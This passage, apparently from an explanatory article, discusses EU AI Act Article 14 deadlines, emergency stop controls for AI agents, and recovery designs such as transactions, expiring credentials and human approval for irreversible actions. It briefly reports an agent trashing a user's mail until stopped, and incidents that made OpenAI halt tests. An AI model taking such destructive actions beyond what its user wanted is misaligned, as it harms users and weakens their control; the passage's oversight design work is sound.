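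These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 14 would probably not have applied to either case above, because sorting one's own e-mail is not normally a high-risk use and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

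Those who think a stop control is enough can argue that inspectors can test it as a single requirement, and that companies already keep backups for other reasons. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this view, since fewer than one action in a hundred appeared irreversible. Its supporters can also argue, correctly, that a stop must never wait for a recovery plan. The control should work even when the backups, the logs and the agent itself have all failed.

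But an action is reversible in practice only if someone has kept the earlier version and notices the change. Yue's emergency stop worked, but it did not restore any mail. The agent's commands moved messages to the trash, a precaution mail services introduced long before agents existed, so she could probably recover many of them. Recovery was harder for OpenAI, which began stopping the tests within hours but took 40 days to restart its largest training run, although much of that time went into new safeguards.

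Article 14 allows the broader view, because it calls for a halt "in a safe state". If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may exist twice and others not at all. Databases have long dealt with this by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. An agent's designers can extend the idea by saving a copy of the files before each task, so the supervisor can stop the task and undo it with one command.

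A stop control is enough when an agent works on a disposable copy with no outside connections, since the supervisor can throw the copy away. An agent with access to real accounts needs recovery built in from the start. Its credentials should cover a single task and then expire, and anything it deletes should go to a store that it cannot empty. Before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a message to a customer, the harness should ask a person for approval. At the rate Anthropic found, that would mean one request in about 125 actions, few enough for a person to read each one properly. The harness would have to recognise those actions reliably, and it should also ask for approval when it can't determine whether an action can be undone.
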